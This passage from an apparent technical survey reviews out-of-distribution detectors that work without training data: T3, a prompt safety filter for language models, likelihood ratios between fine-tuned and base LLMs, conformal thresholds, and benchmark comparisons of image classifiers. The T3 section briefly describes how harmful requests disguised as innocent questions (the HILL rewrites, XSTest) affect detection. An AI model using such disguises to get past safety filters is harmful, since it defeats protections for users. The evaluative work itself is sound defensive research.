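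All of these samples came from the training set, so the experiments measure the effect of having less training data. They don't test how well a sample from elsewhere would replace the training set. Suppose a hospital builds prototypes from its own scans. If its scanner produces darker images than the developer's did, the prototypes will describe dark images, and the detector will accept dark scans as normal. That's what the hospital wants if it's looking for mislabelled knees, but it's a problem if the classifier is unreliable on dark scans, because the detector won't flag the scans the classifier is likely to get wrong.

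### A body of acceptable text

Safety filters for language models usually learn from examples of harmful requests. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that learns only from acceptable prompts and flags whatever differs from them. T3 does not use the internals of the language model it protects, so it works with both closed and open models.

T3 uses three ready-made models to turn each prompt into an embedding. It draws a ball around each acceptable prompt, just large enough to reach its *k* nearest acceptable neighbours, and counts how many of these balls contain a new prompt. For example, if the acceptable prompts are at 1, 2 and 4 on a line and *k* = 1, their balls run from 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 6. A new prompt at 2.5 falls inside two of them, and one at 9 falls inside none.

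T3 also counts the acceptable prompts inside a ball around the new prompt. In all, it computes four numbers per embedding, or 12 per prompt. It then fits a standard model of normal data to the acceptable prompts' numbers and uses it to measure how unusual the new prompt's numbers are.

The size of that last ball depends on the distance to the nearest *other prompts under test*. A batch of similar attacks would therefore produce small balls that contain no acceptable prompts, while a lone attack among ordinary requests might get a larger one. Results on large batches from one source may overstate how well T3 would catch an isolated attack.

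The reference set contained about 40,000 prompts, mostly instructions and questions written for AI assistants. Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, which is the reverse of the FPR95 used elsewhere in this report. The table compares one version of T3 with the best competing filter on each test, so the competing filter differs between some rows.

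| Harmful text from | T3's AUROC | Safe prompts flagged by T3 | Safe prompts flagged by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hateful or offensive tweets) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 86.2% | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% |
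| XSTest (requests that are easy to misjudge) | 58.0% | 87.6% | 73.8% |

The paper's text describes the OffensEval result as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline. That figure compares T3 with DuoGuard, which flagged 75% of safe prompts, but Google's Perspective API did better in the same test, flagging 52%. The reduction is therefore about 26-fold on OffensEval, and it is threefold on Davidson. These are still large reductions for a detector that uses no harmful examples.

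T3's best results may come from recognising the type of text rather than whether it is harmful. In the top rows of the table, the harmful examples are tweets and comments, while the safe ones are instructions to an assistant. A detector that only recognised tweets would do very well on these tests, but it would also flag harmless tweets. T3 does much worse when harmful requests look like ordinary ones, as they do on XSTest.

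In one contrary result, T3 reached an AUROC of 98% on harmful requests that an attack called HILL had rewritten as a student's innocent questions. But those rewrites follow a recognisable pattern, so they may be unusual in a way that more varied disguises wouldn't be.

A reference set of 1,000 acceptable prompts was enough to bring AUROC close to 90%. The set's contents matter more than its size. When Ganguly and colleagues used a collection whose "safe" half contained lists of profanities, T3 and every other method they tried performed about as well as guessing.

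A reference set also lets anyone with suitable text compute statistics that normally require the developer's training set. Ganguly and colleagues computed a mean and a covariance matrix from 10,000 acceptable texts. Mahalanobis distance, which uses both, then separated those texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 94%, compared with 73% for ordinary distance.

### A fine-tuned model and its base

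Someone who fine-tunes a language model on legal documents has two models, a base model trained on general text and a fine-tuned one that is better at predicting legal text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*.

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying together its probabilities for each successive token. The detector's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, here written so that higher means more ID:

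*S*(*x*) = log *p*₍tuned₎(*x*) − log *p*₍base₎(*x*)

The fine-tuned model's probability depends heavily on factors unrelated to the topic, so it isn't enough on its own. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so a long text is always less probable than its own opening. Rare words and awkward grammar also lower the probability. These factors affect the base model's probability in much the same way, so subtracting its log-probability from the fine-tuned model's removes most of their effect and leaves mainly the change that fine-tuning made.

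Suppose a model fine-tuned on posts from internet newsgroups gives each token of a 200-token post a probability of 0.10, while the base model gives 0.08. For each token of a ten-token sentence from a film review, the fine-tuned model gives 0.04 and the base model gives 0.05.

| | Log-probability, fine-tuned | Log-probability, base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup post (ID) | −460.5 | −505.1 | +44.6 |
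| Film-review sentence (OOD) | −32.2 | −30.0 | −2.2 |

The film review looks far more normal by raw probability, but the difference puts the two in the right order. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues ran nearly the same test with Llama 2. Raw probability had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, while the ratio had an AUROC of 100%.

Theory also supports using a ratio. If you knew the ID and OOD distributions exactly, the ratio of an input's probabilities under them would be the best possible test. Here the fine-tuned model stands in for the ID distribution and the base model for the OOD distribution. Using the base model this way assumes that unexpected inputs are ordinary human writing.

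Spam text messages break that assumption. Their senders deliberately misspell words, and both models assign those misspellings low probability, so the subtraction cancels the signal that would have identified the spam. On a collection of text messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 96% for the raw probability. On Enron's emails, where the spam reads more like normal prose, the ratio did better, with 99% compared with 72%.

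The ratio separated some closely related requests to a voice assistant almost perfectly. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of ID request, it reached 92%, while a Mahalanobis-based detector that used their labels reached 98%. A user with labelled fine-tuning data should therefore consider using the labels as well.

Short questions give the models little information. For MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio on the question alone had an AUROC of 21% when the OOD questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues raised the AUROC to 74% by having the model write an answer and computing the ratio for the answer given the question. With a model fine-tuned for law, the same method reached only 39%, while scoring the answer alone reached 91%. Scoring the answer alone did better than chance in all their tests, so it is the safest choice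 for someone who can't compare the options.

MetaMath and its base are both public, so anyone can download the pair and compute the score without the fine-tuning data. That data acts as the reference only through its effect on the weights. An outsider can't compute the score if the developer releases a fine-tuned model but not its base.

### Whether an input is normal for the task

These methods test whether an input is normal for a particular task, which they can do without recovering the missing training data. In the terms used for the online shop's customer assistant, they detect inputs that are out of scope, not inputs that the training data failed to cover.

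This is mostly an improvement for the shop, because a detector built on its past messages would flag the chest X-ray. It would still accept the refund question in a rare language if customers had written in that language before.

Critics of the case for data-free detection can build on this. Most people who install a detector have a task in mind and want to know when an input doesn't belong to it. A radiology department knows it expects chest X-rays. A shop can list its products on the first day, and by the end of the first month it may have 1,000 real messages. If both can build a good reference this easily, it matters little to them that the developer keeps the training set private, and Premise 3 is false for the users the argument is supposed to help.

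This objection is right for narrow, stable tasks. A shop with 1,000 typical messages should use them rather than choose a detector that ignores them. The argument for data-free detection therefore depends on users in other situations.

Some users, such as a farmer who has just downloaded a plant-disease classifier, may have no sample images yet. The farmer could give CLIP a list of disease names instead, but that helps only if CLIP can recognise the diseases. It may not, since CLIP with class names did worst in the near-OOD tests, where the unfamiliar classes closely resembled the familiar ones. A data-free score can at least rank the first ten photographs the farmer takes.

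Other users' tasks keep changing. When the shop starts selling coffee machines, legitimate questions about descaling will look abnormal compared with last month's messages. Someone has to keep the reference up to date, and a detector that updates itself from the stream can start treating unwanted inputs as normal if they dominate. Data-free scores don't become outdated in this way, although the model behind them may.

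An open-ended assistant is the hardest case because almost any topic is in scope. The 40,000 prompts behind T3 show what is acceptable to ask, and a question in Welsh about marine salvage law is acceptable. But they don't show whether the model has learned enough to answer it.

AI assistants have the clearest need for a data-free detector, but few methods suit them. GEN, ASH and ClaFR were built for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, which an assistant doesn't have. The likelihood ratio applies to language models, but comparing a chat model with its base model would largely measure how much a text resembles the conversations used in fine-tuning. For now, data-free methods are most useful to people who use an image classifier before they have collected any images of their own.

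## Setting the threshold and tuning without training data

A farmer who has just downloaded a plant-disease classifier can compute a data-free score for ten photographs and see which one looks least normal. But the ranking isn't enough to decide whether to distrust any of the classifier's answers. Although AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, raising an alarm requires one. The usual rule is to set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs are accepted, which requires a sample of ID inputs.

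Setting a threshold doesn't require OOD inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that ID data is enough to fix the rate of false alarms, but that trading false alarms off against missed OOD inputs also requires OOD data. The ID inputs can be ones the user has declared normal, such as a farmer's own photographs of leaves.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a small set of normal inputs to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out much of the theory for outlier detection. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, present software that can apply it to a detector someone has already built. With scores where higher means more ID, the steps are:

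1. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
2. Score *n* normal inputs that played no part in building the model or the detector.
3. Compute *k*, the integer part of α(*n* + 1).
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores, and raise an alarm for any input that scores below it.

The guarantee assumes that a new normal input is **exchangeable** with the *n* calibration inputs, meaning that all orderings of the *n* + 1 inputs are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank. It triggers an alarm only if it is among the *k* lowest. The probability of this is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never more than α.

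With 99 leaf photographs and α = 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. With 19 photographs, *k* is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score. With 18, α(*n* + 1) is 0.95, so *k* is 0 and there is no threshold to set. A 5% guarantee therefore requires at least 19 examples, and a 1% guarantee requires at least 99.

The developer's training set would be a poor choice for setting the threshold. Networks often assign higher confidence to images they trained on than to new ones, so a threshold based on training images could reject too many new normal inputs. A user with a few dozen suitable images of their own is therefore no worse off at this step without the private training data.

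The 5% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) stresses. With only 19 examples, the rate for a single set can be much higher. It exceeds 10% if none of the 19 falls in the lowest-scoring tenth of normal inputs, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 999 examples, the rate usually lies between 3.7% and 6.4%.

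*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to pick a stricter threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below α with a chosen confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the farmer could set the threshold at the lowest score from 59 photographs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

Calibrating the threshold doesn't guarantee that the detector catches many OOD inputs. A score that assigned random numbers would also have a 5% false-alarm rate after calibration, and it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. Some real scores perform about as poorly. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that, for a score based on the highest cosine similarity, a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of the images in the traditional OOD sets. The detector therefore caught only 0.7% to 6.3% of those images.

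### When later inputs differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails if the calibration inputs aren't typical of later normal ones. Suppose the farmer calibrates on photographs taken in sunshine, whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 8.36 rejects 5% of them. In autumn the light is worse, and ordinary leaves score one point lower. The same threshold now rejects 26% of them. If the light had instead raised all the scores, false alarms would have become rarer, but more OOD images would have passed.

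Reweighting the calibration set can correct for some shifts. If 20% of the calibration photographs show leaves in shade but 60% of later ones do, each shaded photograph should count three times as much and each sunny one half as much. Hennhöfer and colleagues estimate such weights by comparing the calibration inputs with later ones. The method assumes that what counts as normal hasn't changed, and it can't help if the calibration set has no shaded photographs.

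The detector may miss a mild shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested post-hoc scores on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the ImageNet classes, and on another dataset close to ImageNet. Most scores had an AUROC between 54% and 59%, so they barely separated these images from the original ones.

A long run of inputs contains more evidence than any single one. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to accumulate it, which starts by giving each input a p-value:

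*p* = (number of calibration scores at or below the input's score + 1)/(*n* + 1)

A running total starts at 1, and each new input multiplies it by a factor such as 0.5/√*p*, where *p* is the input's p-value. A typical input with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, while an unusual one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three such unusual inputs in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so reaching it is a good reason to recalibrate. This bound strictly requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set doesn't ensure.

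### When most alarms are false

Even a correctly calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. The table extends the earlier example to other shares of OOD inputs. As before, there are 10,000 inputs, and the detector catches 60% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones.

| OOD inputs | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
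| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | about 500 | 1% |
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 450 | 57% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in all three rows. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, notes that measures using precision (the share of alarms that are real) do reflect the difference between the rows.

Someone who has to investigate 555 alarms to find 60 real ones may soon stop looking. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms. If cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% halved the detection rate to 30%, there would be 30 real alarms and about 50 false ones. But a 0.5% guarantee requires at least 199 calibration examples, about ten times as many as a 5% guarantee.

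The user can also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the share of alarms that are false, averaged over many batches, at or below a chosen level α. The user sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is no greater than *k*α/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* lowest p-values.

To flag 60 inputs out of 10,000 with α = 20%, the 60th-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0012. At that threshold, the detector would flag about 12 of the 9,900 normal inputs by chance, which is a fifth of 60. With *n* calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so reaching 0.0012 takes at least 833 examples. In a demonstration on a standard anomaly-detection dataset, Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration examples and set α to 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

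### Why thresholds don't transfer between models

A user with no normal inputs cannot simply copy a threshold from a published experiment, because scores have no common scale. On the Swin network tested by Liu and colleagues, GEN scores ran from about −60 to −40 and energy scores from about 7 to 12.

The scale of a single detector's scores also changes from one network to another. GEN adds up one term per class, so its range depends on the number of classes. On a ten-class network with γ = 0.1, the lowest possible score is −7.9, which occurs when every class has a probability of 10%. A threshold of −50, which is plausible for Swin, would never flag an input on that network.

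Energy scores can differ between networks that give identical probabilities. Suppose normal images score between 8 and 12 on one network, and a second network's logits are each 4 lower. Its probabilities are the same, but its energy scores for those images run from 4 to 8. A threshold of 8 would accept every normal image on the first network but reject nearly every one on the second.

Changing a detector's settings can also shift its scores. Djurisic and colleagues show that the energy scores of both ID and OOD images shift as ASH prunes more of the features, so anyone who changes the pruning percentage has to recalibrate the threshold.

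### Data hidden in the settings

Most data-free scores have at least one adjustable setting, and researchers usually justify its value with test results:

| Setting | Published value for ImageNet | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|
| ASH's pruning percentage | 65 for ASH-B, 90 for ASH-S | Best results on OOD test sets |
| GEN's exponent γ and number of classes | 0.1 and 100 | Results on OOD test sets |
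| ODIN's temperature | Varies | OOD samples |
| Number of directions ClaFR keeps | Enough for 90% of the sum of singular values | The weights determine the number; results on OOD test sets support the 90% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating directly on the test sets doesn't suit real applications. A user who adopts the published values needs no data, but relies on someone else's ID and OOD images and on their own network behaving like the ones in the experiments.

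With ASH, a pruning percentage that works well on one network can barely help on another. For ASH-B, the 65 that worked well on ResNet-50 gave an average FPR95 of 47% on DenseNet-121, barely better than energy's 50%, while 90 gave 30%. For ASH-S, 90 was the best choice on ResNet-50 but barely helped on VGG-16, where 99 worked better. On ResNet-50, raising the percentage from 90 to 99 increased FPR95 from 23% to 40%.

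ClaFR's rule adapts better because it computes the number of directions from each network's weights. The 90% figure is still a convention, and Wang and colleagues compared it with other values on only one network, a ResNet-50.

### Tuning without OOD data

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, studied how to choose settings when nobody supplies OOD examples. They first showed that the choice of OOD tuning set can change which detector comes out best. They then compared three ways of making substitute OOD images:

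- **Noise**: images of random pixels.
- **Adversarial images**: ID images with tiny changes, calculated to increase the classifier's error.
- **Left-out classes**: images from classes removed from the training set. The researchers retrain the network on the remaining classes, so the removed ones are new to it, and repeat this with different random choices of classes. They pick the settings that work best on average and apply them to the original network.

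They tuned five detectors to maximise AUROC, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class version of ImageNet as the ID data. Two of the detectors, VRA (three settings) and PLF (seven settings), reshape a network's features. The table gives average AUROC over five real OOD test sets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | Settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on left-out classes |
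|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| ASH-B | 1 | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1 | 71.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| VRA | 3 | 82.3% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| PLF | 7 | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |

Whether noise or adversarial images worked better depended on the method and the network. On this network, noise worked better for ReAct but much worse for nearest neighbours. For ASH-B, adversarial images worked better on four of the five test sets with this network, but noise worked better on all five with a MobileNet.

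Leaving out classes helped most with the detectors that have several settings. On CIFAR-10, VRA averaged 90% when tuned on left-out classes, 89% when tuned on adversarial images, and 74% when tuned on noise. The paper's text overstates one result, saying that PLF did best with left-out classes on all five test sets for the ImageNet ResNet-50, when its table shows this for only three.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on real OOD images and described the results as generally comparable. That description is accurate for ASH on ImageNet, where the difference was at most half a point, but VRA and PLF each lost about three points on the far-OOD sets.

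The study's methods don't need OOD data, but they still need ID data. Tuning on noise requires real ID images for comparison, and adversarial images are made from ID images. The left-out-class method needs the most, because it requires the labelled training set and enough computing power to train the network many times. On ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues tried six numbers of left-out classes with five random choices each, which required 30 networks. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can't use this method.

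For that user, the more useful finding is that detectors with one setting can match or beat more complicated ones. In the table, ASH-B beat PLF under every tuning method. ASH did poorly on CIFAR-10, so this isn't a general ranking, but extra settings are a disadvantage for someone who can't tune them.

### Options for a user with neither ID nor OOD data

The simplest choice is a score with nothing to tune, such as the highest probability, the energy score or Shannon entropy. ClaFR with its standard 90% setting is also reasonable on networks it suits, though all of these scores still need a threshold.

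A user can do without a threshold by reviewing a fixed number of inputs. If a clinic has time to check 20 scans a day, staff can check the 20 with the lowest scores. This fixes the workload but not the error rate. On a day with no OOD scans, they will check 20 normal ones, and on a day with 50 OOD scans, they will miss at least 30.

Users can also set a rough threshold from unlabelled traffic. Suppose they flag the lowest-scoring 5% of past inputs, without knowing which were normal. If 1% of the inputs were OOD, the threshold would flag at most 5%/99%, or about 5.05%, of the normal ones. If 30% were OOD, it would catch at most a sixth of them, because it flags only 5% of all inputs. Unnoticed OOD inputs in the sample therefore lead mainly to missed detections rather than false alarms.

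Developers could make this easier by publishing a threshold with the model. A single number reveals almost nothing about the training data, but it would apply only to that exact version of the network, detector and settings. It would also be based on the developer's normal inputs, so a clinic with a different scanner would still have to check it.

Otherwise, the user can start without an alarm and inspect every input by hand. Once the farmer has confirmed 19 ordinary leaf photographs and kept all of them, not just the clearest, the lowest score among them can serve as the first threshold. After that, the farmer can add any photograph they check and find normal to the calibration set, whether or not it triggered an alarm.

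## How the two groups of detectors compare in tests

A paper that proposes a detector usually tests it on a few networks, where it usually outperforms the others. Premise 4, that data-free detectors work well enough to use, needs broader tests that run many detectors on the same networks and images. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 networks, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran 22 on several hundred mostly small networks. Neither study groups its detectors by whether they need the training data, but this is easy to do.

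### 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so the networks differ only in how they were trained. One was trained with the original recipe, 15 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs, and 22 on images altered in other ways. Seven started with contrastive or similar training, ten used modern recipes designed for accuracy, and one kept its random filters throughout training.

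Of the eight OOD sets, two are near (SSB-hard and NINCO), three are far (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), and two are "extreme" (handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothes). The eighth contains synthetic images that imitate problems such as a broken sensor.

| What the detector needs from ID data | Detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Highest probability, highest logit, energy, ODIN, GEN, GradNorm, ASH, SCALE |
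| One number | ReAct (a cap), TempScale (a temperature) |
| Averages, ranges or covariances | Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, ViM, KL Matching, SHE, DICE, fDBD, GRAM, ATS |
| Features of many images | k-nearest neighbours, NNGuide |

Whether a detector uses the training set is a poor predictor of its rank. The researchers ranked the detectors by average AUROC on each of the 56 networks, then averaged each detector's ranks. SCALE came first with an average rank of 5.2, followed by GRAM (6.5), NNGuide, ASH and fDBD. Two of these five, SCALE and ASH, are data-free. TempScale, KL Matching and the highest-probability detector all ranked low, and they come from three different rows of the table.

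SCALE, a successor to ASH, rescales the features without setting any of them to zero. At each of many layers in the network, GRAM measures how strongly pairs of channels respond together and compares the results with the ranges it recorded from training images.

SCALE's lead is fragile, since the 95% confidence interval for its average rank (4.1 to 6.2) overlaps with GRAM's (5.8 to 7.2). An average rank of five also means that about four other detectors beat it on a typical network. Like GEN, SCALE benefited from tuning on ID and OOD images for each network, while GRAM had no settings to tune.

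### More accurate classifiers can be worse for detection

Across all the networks and detectors, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated (0.04), despite the common assumption that a more accurate classifier makes OOD inputs easier to detect. Up to the original network's accuracy of 76%, detection improved with accuracy (a correlation of 0.38), mostly because strong adversarial training damages both. Above 76%, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.08).

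A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well detectors work on it. Two networks trained with closely related modern recipes both reached 80.1% accuracy, but AUROC averaged 85% on one and 76% on the other. On the most accurate network (80.9%), AUROC averaged 74%, the same as on a network whose accuracy adversarial training had cut to 56%.

The next table shows results for two detectors under four training recipes, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. CutMix is like MixUp but pastes part of one image into another instead of blending them. TorchVision 2, a recipe from a widely used software library, combines both with several other techniques.

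| Training recipe | Accuracy | Highest logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

These recipes make feature vectors shorter and less varied, and the highest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero also rises more than a hundredfold. ReAct relies on a pattern of unusually large features in OOD images that fades as the recipes get stronger. On the last network, ReAct accepts nearly nine in ten OOD images as ID.

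Nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance lost less performance, and Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for networks trained this way. However, all three need statistics from the training set. Someone without that data can still use the detector with the best average rank, but has fewer reliable choices on a modern network. The main one is GEN, whose AUROC hardly fell on highly accurate networks.

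The paper attributes stability partly to "richer internal representations", but the results don't support that explanation on its own. ReAct uses the network's features and its performance collapses, while GEN uses only probabilities and stays fairly steady. The paper's fuller explanation is more convincing. It holds that a detector stays stable if its rule doesn't depend on the absolute size of particular activations. GRAM lost an average of 1.7 points of AUROC compared with its result on the original network, and fDBD lost 2.2.

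GRAM's success is also hard to interpret because, unlike most of its rivals, it uses both early layers and training-set statistics. None of the eight data-free detectors uses early-layer activations, so the study can't separate the effect of those layers from that of the data. Detectors that use a network's stored batch-normalisation averages could have helped, but the study didn't include any.

Early layers matter most for images that look easy to detect. Detection was generally worst on near-OOD images, but results often varied most between networks on the digits, clothes and synthetic images. A detector that performs fairly well on near-OOD photographs may therefore still accept a picture from a broken sensor.

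A breakdown of the variation in AUROC shows why no detector did best in every test. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, and for about a third when the researchers left out the near-OOD sets. A detector's place in a published ranking therefore depends mostly on how well it suited the networks tested.

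### Convolutional networks and transformers

In a small check on four vision transformers, detectors that reshape activations did much worse than on the ResNets, while distance-based detectors stayed fairly stable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, whose analysis first appeared in November 2025, made architecture central to their comparison, testing 280 copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network, and 40 vision transformers fine-tuned on the same four datasets of small images.

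They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the ID images and sorted the sets into near, mid and far. Photographs of house numbers, for instance, are at mid distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet. The table lists the detectors that most often came first or were statistically indistinguishable from the winner. An asterisk marks those that use training-set statistics.

| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
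|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, highest logit, NNGuide* | CTM, fDBD*, energy | CTM, fDBD*, NNGuide* |
| Fine-tuned transformer | No clear leader | Kernel PCA error* | pNML*, residual*, ViM* |

CTM matters most for premise 4. It scores an input by the highest cosine similarity between its features and any class's weight vector:

*S*(*x*) = max₍c₎ cos(*w*₍c₎, *z*)

As first proposed, the detector compares the features with class means, which are computed from training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the weights instead, so their version is data-free, although they group it with detectors that work on features. Their version was also the strongest single choice at every distance when they compared eight frequently successful detectors on another convolutional network, ResNet-18.

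CTM and fDBD may overtake energy at larger distances because they are much less sensitive to the length of the feature vector. If an OOD image's feature vector doubles in length, its logits roughly double too, so its energy score looks more normal, but its cosine with each weight vector stays the same.

The weights can replace class means only if the two point in similar directions. Converted to a cosine, where 1 is perfect alignment, the study's measure of this was 0.94 to 0.98 on VGG-13 but only 0.37 to 0.57 on the fine-tuned transformers. The weights are therefore a much worse substitute on those transformers, which were pretrained on ImageNet and kept feature directions unrelated to their new classes. A statistics-based detector was the best choice in at least 64% of the transformer tests.

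This loss is smaller than it seems for outsiders, because the statistics came from the small datasets used for fine-tuning, not from the pretraining data. People who fine-tune a downloaded transformer have that dataset themselves, so they can compute the same statistics even if the developer never discloses the pretraining data.

### 47 ready-made ImageNet classifiers

The same researchers tested 47 ImageNet classifiers from a public library on eight OOD sets, including the five standard ones from the OpenOOD benchmark. They measured performance with AUGRC, the share of inputs that are both OOD and accepted, averaged over all thresholds. They report it in thousandths, and lower is better. If half the inputs are OOD, a difference of one thousandth corresponds to 0.4 points of AUROC.

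For each family of networks, the table shows the single detector whose AUGRC is closest, on average, to that of the best detector for each network and OOD set. Average gaps are in thousandths of AUGRC. Rényi entropy, which is related to the usual Shannon entropy, is data-free. NCI combines the length of the feature vector with its alignment to the final layer's weights.

| Networks | Best on near OOD | Best on far OOD |
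|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 16 recipes | Rényi entropy (1.1) | NCI (2.3) |
| Vision transformers, 8 | Mahalanobis++ (2.0) | Mahalanobis++ (0.8) |
| Swin, 6 | NCI (5.2) | Mahalanobis++ (1.1) |
| ConvNeXt, 6 | Mahalanobis++ (1.1) | Mahalanobis++ (0.9) |
| Others, mostly convolutional, 11 | Rényi entropy (1.0) | NCI (3.5) |

Over all 47 networks, the best single detector was ordinary entropy for near OOD (2.8) and fDBD for far OOD (3.3). Someone using an ordinary convolutional classifier therefore loses very little on near-OOD images by relying on the output probabilities. For the transformers and ConvNeXt, the evidence favours Mahalanobis++, which needs class means and a covariance matrix.

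fDBD needs far less. It measures how far an input lies from the boundaries between its predicted class and the others, then divides by the distance between the input's features and their average over the training set. For a ResNet-50, that average is 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. A developer could publish it with practically no effort.

Two features of the tests affect these results. First, the study compares OOD images only with ID images that the classifier got right. This favours confidence scores such as entropy, whose main weakness is misclassified ID images.

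Second, some of the Swin and ConvNeXt models were trained on the larger ImageNet collection, so their training data may have overlapped with ImageNet-O and SSB-hard.

Choosing a good detector for an unfamiliar network is still an unsolved problem. Shortlists based on measurements of a network's features and weights did not consistently beat random ones, although earlier results suggested that such measurements could predict which detectors would suit a network. On the 47 ImageNet networks, the best detector in a predicted shortlist of about eight had an average shortfall of 1.05, against 1.25 for random shortlists of the same size. On the fine-tuned transformers, the average shortfall was 3.0 for predicted shortlists and 2.1 for random ones.

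In the small-image tests, the single measurement most closely related to the ranking of detectors always came from the final layer's weights. Measuring those weights doesn't require the training data, so people without it may be able to use much of a better predictor if one appears.

### How much of the gap comes from the data

Across six ImageNet classifiers in tests by Liu and colleagues, ViM, which uses the training data, beat GEN, which doesn't, by three points of AUROC on OpenOOD's far sets (93% against 90%) and by nine points on ImageNet-O. Neither gap isolates the value of the training data, because ViM also uses the classifier's features, while GEN uses only its output probabilities. The ImageNet-O gap probably exaggerates that value, because the dataset's creators selected images that fool a classifier's confidence.

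A detector's formula can matter more than its access to training data. On the 47 ImageNet networks, the average shortfall was 16.0 thousandths for the original Mahalanobis detector, 7.8 for CTM and 7.2 for Mahalanobis++. The two Mahalanobis detectors use the same training images, so feature normalisation alone accounts for the difference of 8.8 between them. Mahalanobis++ uses full training statistics and CTM uses none, yet their shortfalls differ by 0.6. A researcher who compared CTM only with the original Mahalanobis detector would have concluded that training data makes detection worse.

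The choice of baseline can mislead in the other direction too, for example when a comparison includes ASH-P but leaves out the much stronger ASH-B. Tuning on validation images that an outsider doesn't have can also mislead.

### One detector with and without training statistics

A cleaner test keeps the formula and changes only where its numbers come from. Liu and colleagues did this with ReAct, which sets its cap at a percentile of the training set's features. Their data-free version, ReAct*, uses the same percentile of the current input's own features. They combined each version with two scores on six networks, and the table gives average AUROC over four OOD sets.

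| Network | Energy | With ReAct* | With ReAct | GEN | With ReAct* | With ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.4% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 84.6% |
| RepVGG | 76.3% | 77.6% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 71.3% | 71.6% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| DeiT | 72.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
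| ViT | 94.9% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Average | 80.1% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

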